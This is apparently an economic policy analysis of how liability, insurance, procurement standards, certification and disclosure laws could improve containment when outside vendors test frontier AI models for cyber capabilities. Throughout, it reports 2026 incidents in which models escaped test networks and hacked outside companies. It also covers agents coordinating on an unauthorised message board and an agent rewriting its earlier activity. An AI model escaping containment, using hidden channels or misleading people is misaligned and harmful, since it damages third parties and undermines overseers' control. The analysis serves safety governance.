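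Shared AI models create the same difficulty on a larger scale. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses spreading across many insurers' clients at once. Some executives told Reuters that the industry was discussing exclusions for this kind of event too.

Insurance premiums understate the risk of extreme losses because every policy has a limit. The one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion catastrophe, from the earlier example, adds $10 million to the average cost of a failure. A policy with a $50 million limit would pay at most $50 million for that catastrophe, so its premium would reflect only $50,000 of the $10 million. Even a vendor that bought the largest policy on the market could pay almost nothing for the risk of a disaster.

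Large labs cannot insure themselves fully either. CSIS reports that OpenAI has at most roughly $300 million of cover and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Limited cover need not weaken deterrence much, because a lab that pays for damage itself has a strong incentive to prevent it, as long as it has the money.

### Making insurance compulsory

A vendor with few assets has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In the example, a fully liable vendor that can pay at most $8 million in damages has a total expected cost of $1.31 million without insurance. Full cover at a fair premium based on its level of care would raise that to $1.90 million, because the vendor would start paying for losses that outsiders would otherwise bear. Some clients will insist on insurance, and Armilla markets its policies to companies whose customers want proof of AI cover.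 But a lab has more reason to require a policy that protects the lab itself than one that compensates third parties.

A law could require insurance for dangerous tests, but whether this would improve containment depends on what insurers observe. If the premium depends on the vendor's care, the same vendor's spending rises from $607,000 to $900,000. If the premium is the same regardless of care, spending falls to $216,000 and the chance of failure rises from 7.1% to 15.8%. Outsiders would at least receive full compensation, but the total expected cost would rise from $2.02 million to $3.38 million. Even with a $4 million deductible, the vendor would spend less than it did uninsured.

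A mandate should therefore require every insurer to verify isolation. Otherwise vendors could look for the insurer that asks the fewest questions, as buyers of cyber insurance did for two decades. The mandate would also become a ban if no insurer offered the required policy. CSIS makes a similar point about business in general, that for many companies an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. A ban might be reasonable for a vendor that cannot show its network is closed, but it would be a mistake if insurers had just decided that the market was too small.

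### The nuclear precedent

Since 1957, the United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance and has limited liability for accidents. Private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident, and companies would not build reactors without protection from it. The Price-Anderson Act required operators of large reactors to buy all the private insurance available, then $60 million, and added $500 million of government indemnity. It capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million.

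Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Each large reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the operators' liability. Congress has promised to consider further compensation for larger losses but has not guaranteed it. In 2024, Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

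The cap has drawn two main criticisms. One is that it may leave victims short after a very large accident. In 2016, Japan's government put compensation for the Fukushima disaster at nearly ¥8 trillion, or about $70 billion at the time. The other is that the cap is a subsidy, since operators pay nothing for the risk above the limit. The Congressional Budget Office suggested in 2008 that this subsidy was worth about $600,000 per reactor per year, while earlier academic estimates ranged from about $2 million to more than $20 million. The estimates differ largely because the risk of very rare accidents is hard to estimate, and it would be at least as hard to estimate for AI.

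Removing the liability cap does not ensure that a company can pay for the damage, however. Japanese law set no limit on the liability of Fukushima's operator, Tepco, but the company needed state support to compensate victims.

The effect of a cap on damages from evaluations would depend on how much the capped party could pay. An $8 million cap would not change the behaviour of a vendor that can pay only $8 million. The same cap would cut containment spending from $900,000 to $607,000 at a lab that ran the test itself and could pay the full $18 million. The case for a cap is therefore much weaker for rich labs than for small vendors, and a vendor's cap should still let outsiders claim the rest of their damages from the lab.

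The shared layer may be the more useful part of the precedent. If labs had to contribute after each other's failures, each would have a reason to care about its rivals' containment. But sharing the losses would also give each lab less reason to care about its own. If four labs split the $18 million equally, the one that ran the test would bear $4.5 million plus its own $2 million, and would spend only $470,000 on containment. The pool would therefore need the power to inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Nuclear operators have a federal regulator, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they also set up an industry body to inspect one another's plants. A pool of four labs would also spread losses across far fewer members than the nuclear pool, which has more than 90 reactors.

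CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses now, on the Price-Anderson model, and introduce it in stages. Woods and Moore were more cautious about cyber risk. Boing Boing's *Why haven't cyberinsurers exerted more pressure on companies* (2019) quotes their advice that governments should not offer reinsurance (insurance for insurers) until they see a shortage of cover. The AI exclusions are some evidence of a shortage, but free or cheap government cover would work like a flat premium. A government that provides a backstop should charge for it and refuse it to anyone who has not verified their isolation.

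A cheaper first step would be to borrow an exercise from the federal terrorism insurance programme, created in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. AI Frontiers explains that the programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks each year. For containment, regulators could ask insurers to estimate what they would owe if a malicious package like Mythos 5's stayed online for a full day and thousands of companies installed it. The estimates would be rough, but they would show which insurers were exposed to the same event and how much of the loss was uninsured.

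## Procurement standards and certification

A lab can demand proof of isolation from a vendor now, without waiting for a lawsuit, a new law or a market in containment insurance, because it decides who receives its unreleased model and on what terms. If the contract requires a closed network, the vendor has to provide one or lose the work.

### What a large buyer will ask for

The level of care a buyer requires in a contract depends on whose losses the buyer counts. In the running example, a containment failure costs the vendor $2 million and outsiders $18 million. Suppose it also costs the lab $3 million in halted tests and bad publicity.

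| Whose losses the contract reflects | Spending on containment | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's | $216,000 | 15.8% |
| The vendor's and the lab's | $400,000 | 10.0% |
| Everyone's | $972,000 | 4.7% |

Raising the security budget from $216,000 to $400,000 costs the vendor about $68,000, after allowing for the failures it avoids, and saves the lab $174,000. The lab can cover the vendor's cost through a higher fee and still save money. Raising the budget further to $972,000 would cost the vendor another $466,000 and save the lab only $160,000, so the lab stops at $400,000, even though outsiders would gain $961,000 from the larger budget.

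A government has more reason to count outsiders' losses, since many outsiders are its own citizens. It can require strict containment in its contracts with evaluators. When it buys AI models, it can also require the lab to use only evaluators with verified isolation. Brundage and colleagues propose a related condition, that frontier AI companies selling to governments carry explicit insurance for AI risks. A government may still undercount losses abroad, such as those caused when a model escapes from a test in London and attacks a server in Poland.

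Governments also have less bargaining power over labs than their size suggests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the American scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House completed in August, is also voluntary. An agency that depends on a lab's cooperation will find it awkward to dictate how the lab manages its vendors, but it can still impose terms on its own contractors without asking any lab.

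### Minimum standards and who sets them

A buyer's condition binds only that buyer's suppliers, while a minimum standard keeps every supplier below a certain quality out of the market. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) extends Akerlof's model of hidden quality to professions such as medicine and shows when a minimum standard helps.

A minimum quality standard can restore trade in Akerlof's used-car example. Car quality there is spread evenly from 0 to 2, buyers value each car at 1.5 times its worth to the owner, and nothing sells because buyers cannot see quality. Suppose the law bans cars below quality m. At a price p, the cars for sale range in quality from m to p, so the average one is worth 0.75(m + p) to a buyer, and buyers will pay any price up to 3m. If m is two-thirds, the price can reach 2, and even the owners of the best cars will sell. The market then produces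 eight-ninths of the gains it would produce if buyers could see quality. The other ninth is lost because the ban removes cars that some buyers would have bought at a low enough price.

In Leland's more general model, a standard is most likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, demand falls little as the price rises, better quality is cheap to provide, and buyers place little value on poor quality. Cyber evaluations meet some of these conditions. Checking a network for open connections is cheap, and labs have few substitutes for an outside test. The last condition is doubtful because a lab can get a usable score from a leaky test.

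Leland also warned against letting sellers set the standard. A strict standard keeps out competitors and lets the remaining sellers charge more, so a profession that sets its own standards may set them too high. He thought it could also set them too low, but that this was less likely.

His model has no outsiders, so its lesson changes when applied to evaluations. In the earlier example with three grades of containment, strict vendors lose out to careful ones that charge less. If strict containment became compulsory, a strict vendor could make up to $100,000 per contract, so it would lobby for the rule. The public would also benefit, because strict containment was the only grade worth its full cost. Labs would be more likely to set the standard too low, because they pay for containment while outsiders receive much of the benefit.

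### Anthropic's conditions for testers

On 31 August, Anthropic published the most detailed buyer's standard so far. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply in full wherever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own sandbox, testing software or agents. Customers using models with the normal safeguards are exempt. Anthropic was still preparing separate practices for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

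First, cyber evaluations should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and the keys that give access to the model should stay outside it. This isolation addresses the externality most directly, because it sets a level of protection that does not depend on how much the vendor would lose from a leak. If a test needs internet access, the vendor has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.

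The partner must then verify the set-up before every evaluation, which addresses shared responsibility because the partner can no longer assume that the lab is checking. Anthropic also wants partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real runs begin. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If it gets out, it should stop and report. This may reveal dangers the evaluator had not thought of, so it also addresses the ignorance that contributed to the 2026 failures.

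Trial escapes are less useful against rare events. If a model finds a hidden route out in one run in 10,000, a hundred trial runs would have only a 1% chance of revealing it, while an evaluation of 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of a leak. Anthropic recognises the difficulty and recommends testing "at length" beforehand, which is hard to do within Irregular's short deadlines.

Partners also have to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because a model given an impossible task tends to try other ways to finish it. Every prompt has to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. It should give these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that there is no internet, as the prompts in Irregular's tests wrongly did. Writing down the scope also forces the lab and the vendor to check whether they agree on it, which might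 have exposed the "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular.

The last condition is live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. This limits the damage to outsiders. It could also reduce hidden action, because a careless vendor is more likely to be caught. But that requires the lab to learn about the alert, and Anthropic requires only that the alert reach "a human", who may well be the vendor's employee.

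In its published conditions, Anthropic names no one to check that partners comply and sets no penalty for those that don't, though its private contracts may do both. Under the published conditions alone, partners inspect themselves, and those that breach the conditions lose whatever business Anthropic decides to withdraw.

The more the standard demands, the larger that threat has to be. If meeting the standard takes $400,000 per programme, a vendor that ignores it and spends $216,000 is better off by about $68,000. If Anthropic inspects one programme in ten, being caught has to cost the vendor more than $680,000 to deter this. If the standard takes $972,000, the vendor gains about $533,000 by cheating, and the penalty has to exceed $5.3 million at the same inspection rate. A lab could plausibly make the smaller threat by withholding a contract or two. To make the larger one, it would probably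 have to drop the vendor altogether, which would hurt the lab when there are few others to hire. Inspecting every programme would reduce the larger penalty to $533,000, and to inspect network isolation, the lab need only try to reach the internet from a test machine.

### Other standards by December 2026

OpenAI has published less about containment at its vendors. In August it promised to review its third-party testing "in the coming weeks" and to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other labs to improve shared practices. It appears not to have published any results of the review by early December. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. One of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes.

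OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users of AI to secure the systems they control. It does not list evaluators, although a vendor that runs a lab's model might count as a user.

The Frontier Model Forum is the natural body to issue a standard shared by labs. Its August 2025 report on third-party assessments described its members' practices and stated that prescribed standards did not yet exist. The Forum has since published on topics such as managing advanced cyber risks, but it does not appear to have issued a containment standard for testers. Irregular's promised white paper would be the first such standard from a vendor. OpenAI plans to take part, which could correct for the bias of a seller writing its own rules. However, both companies want realistic tests, and neither represents outsiders.

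Government bodies have issued guidance that imposes no obligations. The American *Key Practices*, published in October by NIST and two security agencies, are voluntary. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, does not appear to have issued a separate containment standard for evaluators. UK AISI tightened its own controls and described the changes, hoping to help others doing similar work. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) discusses future best practice that could inform formal standards, but the institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

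An international network of ten government members, including Britain, the United States and Japan, completed its first guide to evaluation practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The announcement came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, too early for the guide to draw on most of the year's failures. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, had also matched the kinds of access evaluators receive to the risks that access creates and ways to reduce them. Experts reviewed that work in January and February, also before the disclosures.

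Australia's guidance is closer to what a vendor would need. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber defence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November for organisations that test models with reduced safeguards or with access to tools and networks. The agency advises them to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its permissions, to give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's scope-setting rule is therefore a useful addition to a closed network but a poor replacement for one.

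A lab could make the Australian guidance binding by copying it into its contract with a vendor. Without a common standard, each lab would write its own conditions, and a vendor with four clients might spend more time on paperwork than on securing its network. A common standard would let one inspection serve all four clients.

### When the certified party pays

Certification could provide that inspection. A certifier examines the vendor once, and every lab can rely on the result. The vendor usually chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient.

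Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first presented in 2006, examined a seal for good privacy practices that websites paid a company called TRUSTe to display. It compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million popular sites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam and unwanted software. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, which vetted applicants more strictly, did not show this pattern.

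The study is observational, so it does not show that a seal made any site worse. Edelman attributes the pattern to untrustworthy sites being more eager to get seals. The same could happen among evaluation vendors. A vendor with a good reputation already receives the price of careful work, so it gains little from a certificate. In the earlier example, a careless vendor could gain up to $800,000 per contract from a certificate if the certifier does not check its work closely.

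Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria examined a more technical kind of certification, the Common Criteria, in *Certification and Evaluation* (2009). Under this international scheme for assessing product security, a manufacturer hires a licensed laboratory to evaluate its product. They argue from incentives and past cases, without an experiment. A manufacturer wants its certificate quickly and cheaply, so it looks for the least demanding laboratory, and laboratories with a reputation for toughness lose business. The people who depend on the product have no say in which laboratory is chosen.

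A year earlier, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson had found in *Thinking Inside the Box* that someone with basic technical skills could tap two widely used, certified card payment terminals to record customers' card details and PINs. Both terminals had passed a process meant to find weaknesses of this kind, although two devices are too few to establish a failure rate.

The best evidence on who should pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The law required certain plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In the control group, plants went on choosing and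 paying their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the experiment changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard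 deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. For instance, random payment might have achieved little without repeat measurements. The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them for bad readings. Evaluation vendors have no such regulator, so an honest report of an open connection would improve containment only if labs refused to send models to a vendor that failed.

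Inspectors can measure much of containment, as they can with air pollution. An attempt to reach an outside address either succeeds or fails, and a second inspector can repeat it. Labs could pay into a fund that hires inspectors at a fixed fee and has others repeat some of the checks. Assigning inspectors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, which had many auditors to draw on, because the people best able to inspect a cyber range mostly work for labs or competing evaluators. An inspector from a rival vendor might be too harsh, or might be lenient in the hope of similar treatment later. Staff from a national cyber agency would avoid that conflict of interest.

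### Assurance levels and the auditor's own security

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to labs, work under standard terms that stop a lab from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

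The main options for funding auditors all have drawbacks. A fund financed by the labs could follow the Gujarat model, but the labs would want a say in how it spends their money. Governments could pay, but they would have to keep paying when budgets were tight. Insurers have a direct interest in accurate reports on the companies they cover, but few sell much AI insurance. Philanthropists can support a nonprofit auditor without asking for a favourable report, but the auditor can become dependent on one large donor.

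To show how much confidence an audit deserves, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which relies more heavily on what the lab provides and mainly covers particular systems | A baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the lab's statements and a wider look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced labs |
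| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and broader checks of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the lab | Not yet feasible |

Reaching a higher level depends on access the lab controls. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a recent dispute over such access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that followed in November appeared much more restrictive.

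The levels grade what an auditor can establish about a lab, not how well the auditor contains the models it tests, so an audit could in principle reach AAL-4 on a test network that a model could escape. The proposal does include measures to stop auditors from leaking a lab's secrets, but an auditor could follow all of them and still let a model attack a third party's server. Deeper access can even increase this danger if it means handling a more capable model with fewer safeguards.

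Other parts of the proposal could fill the gap with little change. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors in tiers, with endorsements for specialties, and containment could be one of them. Their "auditor of auditors" could inspect test networks and withdraw accreditation from auditors whose networks fail. They also want auditors to receive any legal protection only if they follow established best practices, which could include isolation. Anyone auditing a whole company ought to ask how it vets its outside testers. A good auditor who asked Anthropic this in the spring of 2026 might have found that nobody was checking Irregular's network.

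### What a standard costs

A written security standard can become outdated as models grow more capable. The network that OpenAI's models escaped from in July would have passed a reasonable checklist of the time. In November, OpenAI reported that the incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A vendor with an outdated certificate may be worse off than one with none if its staff and clients stop checking for weaknesses because of it.

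Anthropic's trial escapes are a partial answer, because the test gets harder as the models improve. A standard could also expire whenever a substantially more capable model arrives, requiring the evaluator to requalify. Brundage and colleagues similarly say that audit findings should lapse once the main assumptions behind them stop being true. But no fixed list of requirements would have covered everything that went wrong in 2026.

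Small evaluators bear the highest compliance costs per programme. If live monitoring costs $500,000 a year, a vendor that runs 20 programmes pays $25,000 for each, while a nonprofit that runs two pays $250,000 for each. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators already get days with a model where they used to get weeks, and that advanced security tests are becoming too expensive to build. A lab that adds containment checks without adding time or money is asking its testers to cut something else, and they will be tempted to cut whatever the lab is least likely to notice.

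Shared tools can lower the cost of security for evaluators. AISI has released evaluation tools that nonprofits around the world use, and it could also release a tested sandbox and monitor. A lab could host the evaluation on its own secure network, although the evaluator would depend on the lab for the evidence as well as the model. A government facility open to accredited evaluators would be more independent, but a single flaw would expose the tests of every evaluator using it.

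Banning internet access also makes tests less realistic, which is why AISI had left its range open. An evaluator can recover some of that realism by copying useful software and documentation onto the closed network before the test, or by building imitation websites for the model to search. But the evaluator cannot copy the whole internet, and a model may behave differently once it detects that most pages are missing.

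Anthropic's exception for tests that need the internet is therefore sensible, but Anthropic has an interest in how the exception is used. Suppose that open access makes a test worth $300,000 more to the lab, but adds $100,000 to the expected losses of the lab and the vendor and $500,000 to those of outsiders. The two companies would agree to open the connection, even though the total added losses would exceed the lab's gain by $300,000. If the public also gained more than $300,000 from a more accurate result, opening the connection would be the right decision. Neither company has much reason to find out whether the public gains that much, so a body that answers to the public, such as a national AI institute, should have to approve use of the exception.

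## Disclosure mandates

Lawsuits, insurance premiums and contract penalties depend on someone outside the vendor learning that a test has leaked. A disclosure mandate is a law that requires a company to report such a leak to a regulator, the people it harmed or the public.

Disclosure gives a vendor two reasons to spend more on containment. Customers who hear of a failure can switch to another vendor, and outsiders who hear of it learn whom to claim compensation from. In the running example, a failure costs the vendor $2 million and outsiders $18 million. Suppose that publicity costs the vendor another $4 million in contracts lost to rivals, and that outsiders who know what happened recover half their losses on average.

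| Who learns of a failure | Vendor's loss per failure | Spending on containment | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2 million | $216,000 | 15.8% |
| Customers only | $6 million | $448,000 | 9.1% |
| Outsiders only | $11 million | $642,000 | 6.7% |
| Both | $15 million | $766,000 | 5.8% |
| Social optimum, for comparison | $20 million | $900,000 | 5.0% |

Publicity alone leads the vendor to spend half of the socially optimal amount on security. Even this may overstate publicity's effect, since Irregular was seeking a much higher valuation within days of Google's confirmation.

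The form of the disclosure also affects the vendor's incentives. A private letter lets the outsider bring a claim, but other customers don't learn about the break-in. If a public report leaves out the vendor's name, customers don't know which vendor to punish. Notice also helps outsiders regardless of the vendor's incentives, because they can change stolen passwords before anyone else uses them.

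### Why silence is hard to interpret

In theory, a mandate might be unnecessary. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed how sellers can end up revealing their quality without being legally required to.

Suppose every vendor knows how often its tests have leaked and can prove it at no cost. Clients can't tell the silent vendors apart, so they pay them all a price based on their average record. The vendor with the best record would earn more by publishing it, so it does. That lowers the average among the silent vendors, which gives the next-best vendor a reason to publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every vendor has published except the worst, which gains nothing by publishing, so clients are right to treat silence as a sign of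 a bad record.

Voluntary disclosure stops working when clients don't know whether the vendor has anything to reveal. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) argues that a seller with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no news.

A vendor that finds a leak can stay silent and look the same as a vendor that never searched for one. Suppose 30% of vendors have had a leak, and a vendor finds out only by searching its records. Vendors that search and find nothing publish the result, and the rest stay silent.

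| Share of vendors that have searched | Chance that a silent vendor has had a leak |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% |

When few vendors search for incidents, a lack of reports hardly changes a client's estimate of whether one has occurred. Before July 2026, labs had little reason to think that any vendor had looked for escaped models, so they could learn almost nothing from the lack of reports.

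People may also be too trusting even when they know that the other side has information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some players saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it, and others guessed the numbers they weren't shown. The guessers assumed that hidden numbers were higher than they were, so the players who saw the numbers gained by hiding low ones.

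Proving that no break-in occurred also takes substantial resources, so a small vendor could have a clean record and be unable to prove it. Anthropic's first search of its records missed a break-in, and its wider search covered about 481 million transcripts.

### The order in which the 2026 failures came out

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic's search (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic then encouraged other labs to do the same. OpenAI got the bad publicity, while much of the benefit went to its competitors and to outsiders their models might have harmed. A lab that counts only its own gains will therefore disclose too little, for the same reason that a vendor spends too little on containment.

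| Case | When it happened | When the lab or tester learned of it | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April to July | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| UK AISI | From 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Unclear | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta's model at Irregular | Early July | Late July, by Irregular's account | First week of August |
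| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |

The January break-in went undetected for about seven months, and Anthropic made it public within weeks of finding it. Google's case went undetected for about two months and then stayed private for another seven weeks. A reporting deadline would have shortened Google's delay considerably, but it would have done little in the January case, where most of the delay came before detection.

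Outsiders learned little from Irregular's public statements. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the flaw had affected other clients. It then published an account after "all relevant customers" had commented, and said it had waited out of respect for their own processes. A reader could easily have taken the quoted phrase to mean that no other lab was involved. A vendor that wants to keep its clients can hardly announce their failures, so without a legal duty to disclose, the client decides what the public learns.

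Sources disagree about when Google learned of the hacks, but July is much better supported than May. 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, says Irregular notified Google in May. Deccan Chronicle's *Google's Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords* (2026), which carries an AFP report based on Google's statement, says the company discovered the hacks in July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also dates the notice to the end of July, which matches what Irregular told Sabin.

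According to *Google’s Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May* (McKay, 2026), Google told the New York Times that Gemini had stopped itself appropriately. Google therefore saw no "model misalignment", meaning behaviour contrary to what people intended, and no need to tell the general public about the hacks. It did make sure the three companies knew, and it reportedly told the federal government.

This reasoning leaves out the vendor's part in the failure. Irregular's network was open however Gemini behaved once it got out, and a lab choosing a tester that August would have wanted to know that a fourth client had been affected. Google also left out details that would have helped outsiders judge the risk. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google named neither the companies nor the version of Gemini.

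Google compared Gemini's conduct to that of ethical hackers, who find flaws for companies through reward schemes, according to 凤凰网. Such schemes invite people to look for flaws, but nobody had invited Gemini. Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, accused Google of trying to "hide behind the norms that have been created in vulnerability disclosure". Those norms let a company keep a flaw quiet until it has fixed it, so that criminals can't use it. They could justify withholding the name of a company with a weak password, but they are a poor reason to withhold the existence of an open test network that Irregular says it had repaired weeks earlier.

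The logic of unravelling implies that observers should have suspected Google by mid-August, when three of its main competitors had made their own disclosures, and that suspicion would have been correct. But Google's silence had no visible consequences until the Wall Street Journal contacted the company, which prompted Google's confirmation, according to 凤凰网.

### What California, New York and the EU require

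California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

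The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four things:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
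- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

None of the 2026 incidents is known to have injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could apply. It doesn't fit Anthropic's four incidents well, because Anthropic found that its models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions. The AISI agent that rewrote its earlier activity misled members of the public, not its developer. OpenAI's agents come closest to meeting the clause, since they coordinated for days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, but a lawyer could still argue that using a hidden channel isn't a deceptive technique. SB 53 therefore probably didn't require a report on any of the Irregular cases, and may not have required one on Hugging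 Face.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for any of the 2026 break-ins. It will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a safety incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered containment failures better. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's, so a similar break-in would probably fall outside it.

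Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, the incident could qualify on either ground, although the second would depend on whose data it was.

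The code of practice turns this into deadlines for the labs that sign it. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, so only the Act's general wording applies to it.

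| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | Without undue delay, or five days for a serious cyber breach under the code |
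| Hugging Face break-in | Arguable | Not yet in force | Probably, unless the testing exemption applies |
| Anthropic's incidents | Probably not | Not yet in force | Probably for the worst, with the same exception |
| Google's incidents | Probably not | Not yet in force | Arguable, since Google says its models took no data |
| UK AISI's incident | Probably not | Not yet in force | Probably not, since AISI found no harm |
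| Duty on the vendor | None | None | None |

The exemption in the EU column comes from Article 2(8), which excludes testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market. Testing in real-world conditions isn't exempt, but that exception is meant for planned trials, not accidents such as a leak. The exemption may still not apply, because the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, and the Commission expects providers to manage systemic risk throughout. If the exemption does apply, the largest gap in European law will be in testing and development, where labs run models with the fewest safeguards.

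The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the exemption put such tests beyond the Commission's reach. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models only since 2 August 2026, after most of the break-ins. Google stayed silent for seven weeks, until after that date, but was not among the companies in the Bloomberg report.

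None of these laws requires vendors to report, because a company that tests somebody else's model is neither its developer nor its provider. California accepts reports from the public, so a vendor could submit one voluntarily. The lab's deadline generally starts when the lab finds out about an incident, and a vendor that says nothing can delay that for months. A better law would require the vendor to tell the lab and the regulator, and leave the lab responsible for its own report.

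These laws also send information to officials, but the vendor in the example sets its budget in response to customers and outsiders. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary of them. If a lab's model breaks into an organisation, none of the three laws requires the lab to tell that organisation. A regulator can pass on a warning or order a repair, but the reports alone would give other labs no reason to avoid a careless vendor.

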